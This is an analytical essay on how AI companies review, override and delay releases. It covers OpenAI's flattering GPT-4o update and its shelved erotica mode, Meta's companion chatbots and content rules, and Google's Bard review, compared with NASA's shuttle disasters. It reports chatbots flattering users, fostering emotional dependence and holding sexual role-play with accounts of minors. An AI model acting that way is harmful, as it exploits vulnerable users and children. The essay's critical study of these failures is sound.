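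Founders set the goals for good and bad releases alike, so that alone is not a reason to blame them for a bad one. Blaming the founder also suggests the wrong remedy, because a different chief executive would have faced the same competition for users and might have chosen the same measures. The Model Behavior team had noticed the problem, so giving it the authority to block the launch might have been enough to prevent the release.

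That authority would be unpopular with some customers, because OpenAI's measurements had partly reflected a real liking for GPT-4o. When the company announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. Some protested that they didn't feel the same rapport with its successor, which had more safeguards against emotional dependence. "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it," one wrote of being told "I love you".

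## ChatGPT's planned adult mode, October 2025 to March 2026

In October 2025, six months after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults. Advisers and employees objected, OpenAI missed two launch dates, and in March 2026 it put the feature on hold indefinitely. Most of the evidence about the five months after Altman's announcement comes from anonymous accounts in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which other outlets summarized.

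### Altman's announcement

On October 14, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without such problems (404 Media). He promised a version that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o" (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT would also allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*, he said wider age checks would come first.

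In May 2024, Michigan Public reported that OpenAI's document on model behavior already raised the possibility of erotica "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said this didn't mean OpenAI was trying to create AI porn.

As recently as August 2025, though, Altman said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. He said the company could do many things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals, "but sometimes we do get tempted." xAI had released its flirtatious companion Ani that summer. Altman didn't strictly contradict himself in October, since written erotica isn't an avatar, but he clearly understood the commercial appeal.

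Altman didn't warn his staff before he posted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting. Some employees may have known about the project and been surprised only that he announced it with a date, but anyone who didn't know the post was coming couldn't have advised him against it.

The next day Altman wrote that the erotica point had drawn far more attention than he expected, and that it was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he also compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not. He said OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

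The argument has some force, since adults can buy erotic novels and a general ban treats them like children. But a chatbot, unlike a novel or film, replies to each person individually and can continue the conversation the next day. Even a perfect age check would not protect an adult who became dependent on the chatbot.

### Objections from advisers and staff

The investor Mark Cuban objected almost immediately, mainly on commercial grounds. He predicted that parents wouldn't trust the age checks and would move their children to other chatbots. He also doubted that the feature was safe for young adults, because nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be.

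Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) to advise the company on healthy uses of AI. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote, so the council never had the authority to block them.

OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, and its members reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it would go ahead anyway.

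The Decoder describes this as a vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says only that the eight members gave a unanimous warning, so there may have been no formal ballot. OpenAI never shipped the feature and therefore didn't override its advisers, but if the Journal's account is right, it was prepared to do so in January.

Employees raised other concerns, including compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material, and people replacing real relationships with chats. The feature was also hard to build. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers added it to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to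 filter out. The Journal reported that OpenAI had similar trouble allowing erotica while blocking child sexual abuse and nonconsensual scenes.

By March, OpenAI planned to launch adult mode with erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman called this "smut rather than pornography", Futurism reports. Excluding images would have prevented the kind of image abuse that Grok had made possible that winter, but not the dependence that worried the council.

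### How many minors could get through

OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age. At one point, the Journal reported, this software took about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so the same error rate across all of them would give:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors treated as adults

Some of those 12 million would never have tried to read erotica, and OpenAI might have required users to switch the mode on. If one in ten had used it, that would be 1.2 million people. But the calculation leaves out minors who would have borrowed an adult's account.

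The calculation also assumes that the error rate would have been the same at launch, although OpenAI had months to improve it. The 100 million is an estimate, since OpenAI doesn't know everyone's age. The software probably makes most of its mistakes with 16- and 17-year-olds, who write more like adults, so they would make up most of the 12 million.

The Next Web reports a second figure, an error rate of about 10%, which it describes as the share of all users whom the software could misclassify. That figure can't replace the 12%, because it may include many adults mistaken for teenagers, an error that annoys those adults but doesn't expose children to adult content.

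OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both claims may be true, but an error rate can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Even with a 1% error rate, the software would have treated a million minors as adults. OpenAI could have reduced that number by requiring stronger evidence of age, such as an identity document, before unlocking the feature. This would have reduced users' privacy and put some adults off, but Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, and verifying someone's age takes more than estimating it.

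### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, opposed adult mode inside the company. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to the opening of the Journal's report, which The Currency reproduces. TechSpot reports that OpenAI told her it was firing her because a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination.

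Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Landymore quotes OpenAI as saying her departure was "not related to any issue she raised" at the company.

It isn't publicly known why OpenAI fired Beiermeister. The timing is suspicious because OpenAI fired her in the same month it told its advisers it would go ahead with adult mode. But nobody has published a message or described a conversation that connects the two. She had already been on leave, so the events that led to her dismissal may have begun earlier. OpenAI and Beiermeister each have a stake in their own account, and neither has given it under oath in public.

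It would help to know when the colleague complained, what any investigation found, and how OpenAI treated other employees facing similar accusations. Companies rarely release this information unless a court orders them to.

Whatever the reason, her dismissal could have discouraged others from objecting, although staff concerns still featured in the March reports.

### Two delays and an indefinite hold

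OpenAI moved the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson told the reporter Alex Heath that OpenAI wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users", such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. The company told Axios that it still believed in "treating adults like adults", but said, "Getting the experience right will take more time". Unlike the first explanation, this suggests that adult mode itself wasn't ready.

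On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Business Today (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed it was "on hold" and that people inside the company had been debating whether to scrap it entirely. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (Newser, 2026) notes that the company cited a lack of hard data on their effects. Cuban had made a similar point in October.

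Android Authority attributes the decision to pushback from staff and investors. Employees worried about unhealthy attachments and minors seeing sexual material, and some didn't see how an erotic chatbot related to OpenAI's mission. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

That week OpenAI also announced the end of its video generator, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an Axios analysis that described the decision as part of a wider shift toward business tools as competition increased.

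Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). In August OpenAI had instead launched a version of ChatGPT with tighter limits on explicit content for users it identifies as 13 to 17 (Elgan, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, 2026). Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that its promised protections didn't work properly (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the heads of safety and ethics announced in August that they were leaving, so different people will have to review adult mode if OpenAI revives it.

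### Review or outside pressure

There is some evidence that internal review worked. Before launch, OpenAI measured its age-checking software's errors, and its engineers discovered that the models produced illegal scenarios. Without testing, OpenAI would have learned about both problems from its users. It then missed two launch dates that it could have met by releasing a worse product.

But no published account describes a reviewer or committee stopping the launch. The council had already given its advice in January, when OpenAI reportedly said it would go ahead, so that advice can't explain the reversal by itself. Difficulty training the models, investors' doubts and the wish to concentrate on business products are plausible additional reasons. The accounts don't reveal which reason was decisive or who made the decision.

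The investors' concerns are also hard to separate from the reviewers'. Adult mode threatened OpenAI's reputation largely because it might harm children or vulnerable adults, a risk the council had warned about. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among its main business risks in a document for investors that same week. The Journal had also made the council's warning public before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature. The advisers may therefore have influenced investors without having any power over the release.

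Most likely, testing and advice exposed the problems, and commercial pressure made OpenAI act on them. Commercial pressure is a weak safeguard, because investors objected because the potential profit was small, and some might have pushed for a launch if erotica had promised a large one. Downloads of Grok rose during xAI's image scandal, so releasing something harmful doesn't reliably hurt a company commercially.

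Altman may have made the final decision himself. In a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman, Florida's attorney general alleges that Altman "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit", but cites no document or witness for that claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of making unfounded safety claims. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). All nine suits were filed after OpenAI shelved adult mode, so they can't have caused that decision.

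### What the promise did to the reviewers

Altman's post publicly committed OpenAI to a launch about two months later, so anyone who still opposed the feature was asking him to break a promise. The council was in a similar position, because OpenAI introduced it on the day Altman announced the feature and briefed it on adult mode about three months later. No reviewer has publicly described softening an objection because of the promise, and several people objected despite it.

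The promise also helped opponents, because it gave parents, campaigners, journalists and investors five months to object to a feature that didn't exist yet. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no such warning. Because Altman had promised age checks first, reviewers could judge the age-check software's error rate against his own condition.

Delays then let OpenAI back away without publicly rejecting the idea. It could say first that other work mattered more, then that it needed research, while insisting it still believed in treating adults like adults. This probably made the outcome easier for Altman to accept. But OpenAI never said its advisers had been right, so the next reviewer who objects to a promised feature can't cite adult mode as a case where the company agreed that an objection should stop a launch.

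## Meta's companion chatbots and Google's Bard

Meta's chatbots were engaging in romantic role-play well before Altman promised erotica for ChatGPT, and teenagers could use them. Messages that came out in a lawsuit describe what Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes, wanted these chatbots to do. In 2023, two reviewers reportedly advised against releasing Google's chatbot Bard, and the head of their team changed their assessment. That dispute did not involve a founder.

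### Zuckerberg's push for looser limits

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and lets people create characters for others to chat with. Many users treat these characters as companions. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025) draws on hundreds of test conversations and on accounts from people who worked on the chatbots.

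By their account, Meta started out cautious. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened the chatbot's limits and made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play.

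Staff warned that the exception would let adults have sexual conversations with characters posing as minors, and let minors have them with any character. Meta overrode the warning, but the account doesn't establish that Zuckerberg made the decision. Staff heard his "too safe" complaint secondhand, and it wasn't an instruction to allow sexual role-play. As at xAI, the managers may have been guessing at what would satisfy their chief executive.

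In autumn 2024, according to employees, he scolded managers for moving too slowly and asked why the chatbots needed such strict limits on conversation. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he reportedly said.

Safety staff had given up on ending romantic role-play altogether and asked Meta instead to stop characters from posing as minors and to keep underage users away from sexual role-play. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg first vetoed a proposal to limit companion chatbots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after a long campaign that drew in more senior executives, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters. Employees and documents from the time support this account. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

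### The messages in the New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, long before the state's separate case against Musk. The suit accused Meta of designing its social media to be addictive and of failing to protect children from sexual predators. Chatbots became an issue only late in the case. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won access to Meta's chatbot records at a hearing on November 7, 2025, although Meta had argued that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible".

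Some of those records became public on January 26, 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes them at length. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, which Sinha did not think "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors".

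Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them. In a February message, an employee whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote that Zuckerberg thought adults should not have romances with underage characters, and that companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

The summary of a February 20 meeting is less favorable to him. It records that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress "general principles of choice and non-censorship". But its example is that adults should be able to have "racier" conversations about sex. Without the proposal, it is hard to tell whether he was also rejecting limits for teenagers.

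The best evidence of an override by Zuckerberg is a March 2024 exchange in which two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The messages were written at the time and give the reason safety staff didn't get a specific safeguard they wanted.

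Even so, this is an employee's account of what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided. Managers can invoke the chief executive's name to end an argument without having asked him. Reuters noted that the documents cited in the filing included no message or memo by Zuckerberg.

The state's argument that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff" is too broad, because he reportedly took the staff's side on underage romantic characters. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Stone's quoted reply doesn't address the parental controls.

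If Zuckerberg did give that direction in early 2024, Meta failed to carry it out. When the Journal's reporters began testing in January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta's own testers had found the same problem. One employee wrote that the chatbot would produce inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even after a user gave an age of 13. Zuckerberg's reported wish for a limit conflicted with his complaints about caution, and a safeguard that a chief executive orders still needs someone to check that it works.

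Senior people also knew about the concerns. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, warned in an email that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" and predicted a backlash.

### The content standards that Meta's reviewers approved

On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The reporter, Horwitz, wrote that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

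One rule in the standards called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that the next sentence forbade describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. According to Global News, another rule allowed a chatbot to describe a child's attractiveness, with "your youthful form is a work of art" as an example. The standards also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

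Meta confirmed that the document was real. After Reuters asked about the passages on flirting and romance with children, Meta removed them. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* quotes Stone as saying that such content was "inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been allowed.

Meta also said the document had been in error, which is hard to reconcile with the wording. The rule allowed romantic talk but barred sexual description, a distinction that appears to have been deliberate. It is more likely that the approvers missed it. A lawyer who signs off on 200 pages may have read only the parts about legal risk, and each department may have assumed that another was looking after children. If so, the approvals provided very little assurance that the rules were safe.

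A bad rule in a document like this does more damage than a bad decision about one release, because Meta's staff used the standards to judge everything else. Suppose a tester posed as a 13-year-old and the chatbot replied with a love poem. The tester would have looked up the rule, found that it allowed romantic conversation with a child, and passed the answer. Adding testers would not have helped, because they would have applied the same rule. Contractors who used it to rate answers for training would have trained the model to give similar replies.

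Some of the standards look like the rules Meta had spent years writing about what its users could post. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform allowing a user to post troubling content and a company producing that content itself through its chatbot.

None of this reporting says that Zuckerberg read or approved the standards. The rule on children fits his reported complaints about caution, but nobody has produced a message connecting the two.

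### Changes to teenagers' access

Meta tightened its rules for teenagers several times between late 2024 and early 2026.

| When | What Meta changed | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Barred registered teen accounts from characters made by users | A long campaign by safety staff and senior executives |
| By April 2025 | Stopped Meta AI's sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors | The Journal showed Meta its test results |
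| August 2025 | Deleted the rules allowing romance with children | Reuters asked about them |
| After the Reuters report | Told its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Public criticism of the standards |
| January 2026 | Removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had a new version | The New Mexico trial was due in February |

Only the first change clearly began with an internal objection. Meta may already have been working on some of the others. But its reviewers had known about the sexual role-play for months or years, and Meta acted within weeks of a reporter's questions in August 2025.

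Meta's April fix was incomplete. The new limit depended on the age on the account, so a 14-year-old who had signed up as an adult got the adult chatbot. In the Journal's last tests, Meta AI still often played along when a user merely said they were underage. Staff in several departments had raised concerns, according to Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things* (2025).

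Meta called the Journal's tests manipulative and said the use they described was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The reporters were trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and their results can't show how often ordinary teenagers had such conversations. But red-teamers test models the same way. Meta's own staff had reached many of the same conclusions, and Clegg was worried about ordinary use.

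In September 2025 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Meta whether it would stop minors from using its chatbots altogether (Markey, 2025, *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*). He also asked for a copy of the content standards, and gave the company until September 29 to answer. The January change came closer to barring minors, though it covered companions and not Meta AI.

### The verdict and the judge's order

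The New Mexico trial had two parts. After the first, in March 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms for young people. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million for youth mental health.

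Most of the case was about Instagram and Facebook, not chatbots. According to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests of Meta's chatbots. In the worst result, the chatbots broke Meta's content policies 67% of the time. A good test should produce a high failure rate when a product isn't ready, so the number matters most if Meta released the version it had tested.

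In the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid was not persuaded by Meta's defense of the chatbots. The company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, yet he wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people weren't using the chatbots as instructed. He found that such misuse was to be expected.

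He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor. His paragraphs on chatbots contain no finding about Zuckerberg or about who approved what. In them, he sets the result Meta must achieve but lets the company decide who reviews a change and who can stop one. He refused the state's request for an outside child safety monitor because he found the proposed standards too vague. Meta must instead report to the court twice a year.

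Another part of the order bars Meta from weakening the required protections for teenagers on its platforms during the order's five years unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. The judge put this rule in his section on teen accounts and sexual exploitation, so it's unclear whether it covers the chatbot limits. Where it applies, Zuckerberg can't loosen a safeguard on his own authority, regardless of his voting share.

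Meta said it would appeal. The order covers only New Mexico, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the company had no deadline for introducing the changes. An appeal stops the five-year period from running, provided Meta pays a bond. KANW (2026) reports that Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask for the money in the meantime. If Meta delays payment and loses, it will owe interest, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), which gives Meta's 2025 profit as about $60 billion, more than sixty times the $942 million total.

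### The assessment of Bard in March 2023

Google built Bard in a hurry after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. Two articles from April 2023 describe its review: Grant and Weise's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, in The New York Times, and Alba and Love's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, for Bloomberg. Both rely partly on anonymous employees.

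Google had asked employees to try Bard before launch. According to Alba and Love, one called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its scuba diving advice could get someone killed. In February an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team handled formal review. Grant and Weise reported that two of its reviewers submitted a risk evaluation in March recommending that Google block the release. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Alba and Love's sources said she had overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21.

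Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with more safeguards and disclaimers.

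Gennai agreed that she had edited the assessment, and her explanation of the reviewers' role would account for a missing recommendation. The two accounts differ mainly on whether she made the risks look smaller. She could have lengthened the list of risks and still softened the description of their severity. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that reached the senior leaders would settle the matter, but Google has not published them.

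Google had a reasonable case for releasing Bard as an experiment. A company learns things from a small release that it can't learn in testing, and ChatGPT was already giving millions of people wrong answers. But the label described Google's intentions better than the risk, because bad diving advice is as dangerous from an experimental chatbot as from a finished one. Bard began with a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Seven weeks later, Google dropped the list and opened Bard to more than 180 countries, still as an experiment. If the label removed the reviewers' right to object in March, Google needed to restore that right before the wider release in May.

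Neither article describes an order from the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or from Page or Brin. Google's leaders had made the competition with ChatGPT urgent. Alba and Love reported that Gennai had told colleagues in December that faster releases might require compromises. Gennai suggested that a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough, where the company might once have wanted 99%, but that child safety would still need 100%.

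Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the Responsible Innovation team after Gennai left the post. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, a successor to the models behind Bard, describes tests by people outside the team that develops the model. The results go to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council and inform decisions on release. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, if a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability, such as help with cyberattacks, a company governance body must also accept a written case that the model is safe enough before general release. Testers outside the development team make it harder for a product team to soften a result, but the Bard dispute was over what the reviewers' own manager did with their findings.

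### Who decided, and who objected in writing

At Meta, employees traced the important decisions to one man, so they at least knew whom to persuade. In late 2024 they persuaded him by recruiting executives he would listen to. If he had still refused, they could not have appealed to anyone above him. At Google, by Gennai's account, a group of leaders made the decision. The two reviewers could in principle have bypassed their manager and appealed to that group, but only if they knew that their recommendation was missing from the document the group received.

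People at both companies wrote their objections down. Sinha's informal message to a colleague survived word for word, and a court made Meta hand it over two years later. The Bard reviewers put their objections in an official assessment, which was a less durable record because their manager could rewrite it. The senior leaders may have approved Bard believing that they had read what the reviewers thought.

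Meta's content standards are in one respect a worse failure than the other disputes, because lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist all approved a rule under which a chatbot could flirt with a child and still comply with company policy. In the other disputes somebody had objected, and a director, a journalist or a court could find the objection. At Meta, an employee who thought the rule was wrong had to argue against the whole review. Power to block a release would not have helped, since the people who might have used it had approved the rule. A reviewer might have caught the problem by testing the rule on one imagined conversation with a 13-year-old.

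## What studies of NASA, Boeing and banks show about override

Investigators have had much better access to some decisions outside AI than to Google's decision on Bard. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission questioned the people who had argued over the launch and published their answers. Researchers have also measured what tends to happen in laboratories and across hundreds of companies when one person has most of the power to decide.

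### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that cold rubber might seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening almost hour by hour.

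The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol had calculated that the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight were at 53°F. That flight also had the worst leak of soot past a seal. In a teleconference with NASA that began at about 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

Managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, attacked this advice. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify the danger. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch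 rule the night before a launch. He said a 53°F limit might force NASA to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then decided among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA it recommended launching.

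When the evidence is thin, the side that has to supply the proof usually loses. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and nobody could. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position with the flattering GPT-4o update.

This override happened inside Thiokol. Hardy wouldn't launch against the company's advice, so Thiokol could in practice have blocked the launch, but its managers gave up that power. The commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". The authority to block a decision is therefore less useful if the people who hold it depend on the people they would have to block.

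The engineers' objection never reached NASA's most senior managers. Thiokol had muted the line, so NASA's listeners couldn't have known how strongly its engineers objected. When Thiokol came back on the line, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody answered. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the issue belonged at his own level, where he and Thiokol had resolved it. The launch director told the commission that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the objection.

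The engineers' presentation may also have hurt their case. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, cites the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that showing the O-ring results from every flight would probably have led to a different decision. When reviewers compare only a few bad cases, others can respond with a counterexample, as NASA did with the flight at 75°F.

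### Normalization of deviance

The commission's findings suggested that managers under pressure to launch knew about the danger and ignored their own rules. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first accepted it. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she calls it the "amoral calculator" model, in which a company breaks a rule when it expects the gain to exceed the likely penalty.

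Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how documents in the National Archives changed Vaughan's mind. She found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it. After each flight, engineers examined the returned boosters, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for instance with heat-resistant putty. The shuttles kept returning, so NASA came to treat the remaining damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and people judge the next departure against the new standard.

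Aldrich told the commission that the booster project no longer classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Staff therefore didn't log it, and he received no reports of it through the system that should have delivered them.

Some facts fit both explanations. In July 1985, after a seal eroded on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights. This could be seen as a manager ignoring a rule or as one following procedure, since NASA had a formal process for waivers. The commission found no system that required higher managers to consider them. Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

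Her explanation fits the preceding years better than the last evening. Thiokol's engineers did not think a launch at 26°F was normal, and they told the managers so. The managers may have sincerely believed that the seals would hold, since they always had, but they still overrode the engineers. Whether they were sincere affects the remedy, because replacing dishonest managers might help, whereas new managers who inherited the same loosened standards would probably have made the same decision.

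AI companies are prone to this kind of drift because they often compare a new version with the one already live. Suppose a test allows each update to be up to 3% more flattering than the previous version. Ten updates that each add 2% would all pass, and the last would be about 22% more flattering than the original. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, since Altman also found the version before the withdrawn update too flattering. A company can catch this drift by also comparing each update with a fixed older version.

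The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch. An AI company can make that many changes in weeks, so its standards could slip much faster. But chatbot users often complain within hours, while NASA could inspect the joints only after a shuttle returned.

### A technical authority outside the shuttle program

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch, and the damage caused it to break apart on its way back, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had stayed silent when they should have acted as a check on the program's managers. It also described a failure from the early 1960s, when NASA's office for reliability and quality was paid for by the human spaceflight program it was meant to check. By 1963 the office had disappeared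 from the organization charts.

The board recommended an independent technical authority. Spaceflight Now reproduced the list of the authority's proposed powers, which closely match the failures before Challenger. Only the authority could grant waivers from technical standards, so a project manager in Mulloy's position could no longer waive a constraint. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick wrote for FlightGlobal.

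NASA reported that its administrator had appointed an admiral, Walter Cantrell, to the role on August 1, 2004. NASA gave individual experts written warrants to set and enforce technical requirements. These experts drew their funding from a central pool and did not report to program managers, but their authority equaled a program manager's only on matters of human safety. If the two disagreed, either could take the dispute to headquarters.

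An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. But Kestenbaum (2005), in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, reported that some of the group's members wrote a personal appendix accusing the agency of "smugness substituting for knowledge".

The original arrangement lasted less than two years. In early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments, where it included engineers who worked on the projects. Program managers still couldn't change the technical requirements for safe operation. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe a later version with separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health. NASA kept the idea that someone outside the program must approve exceptions, but gave up the separate body of experts it had created after Columbia.

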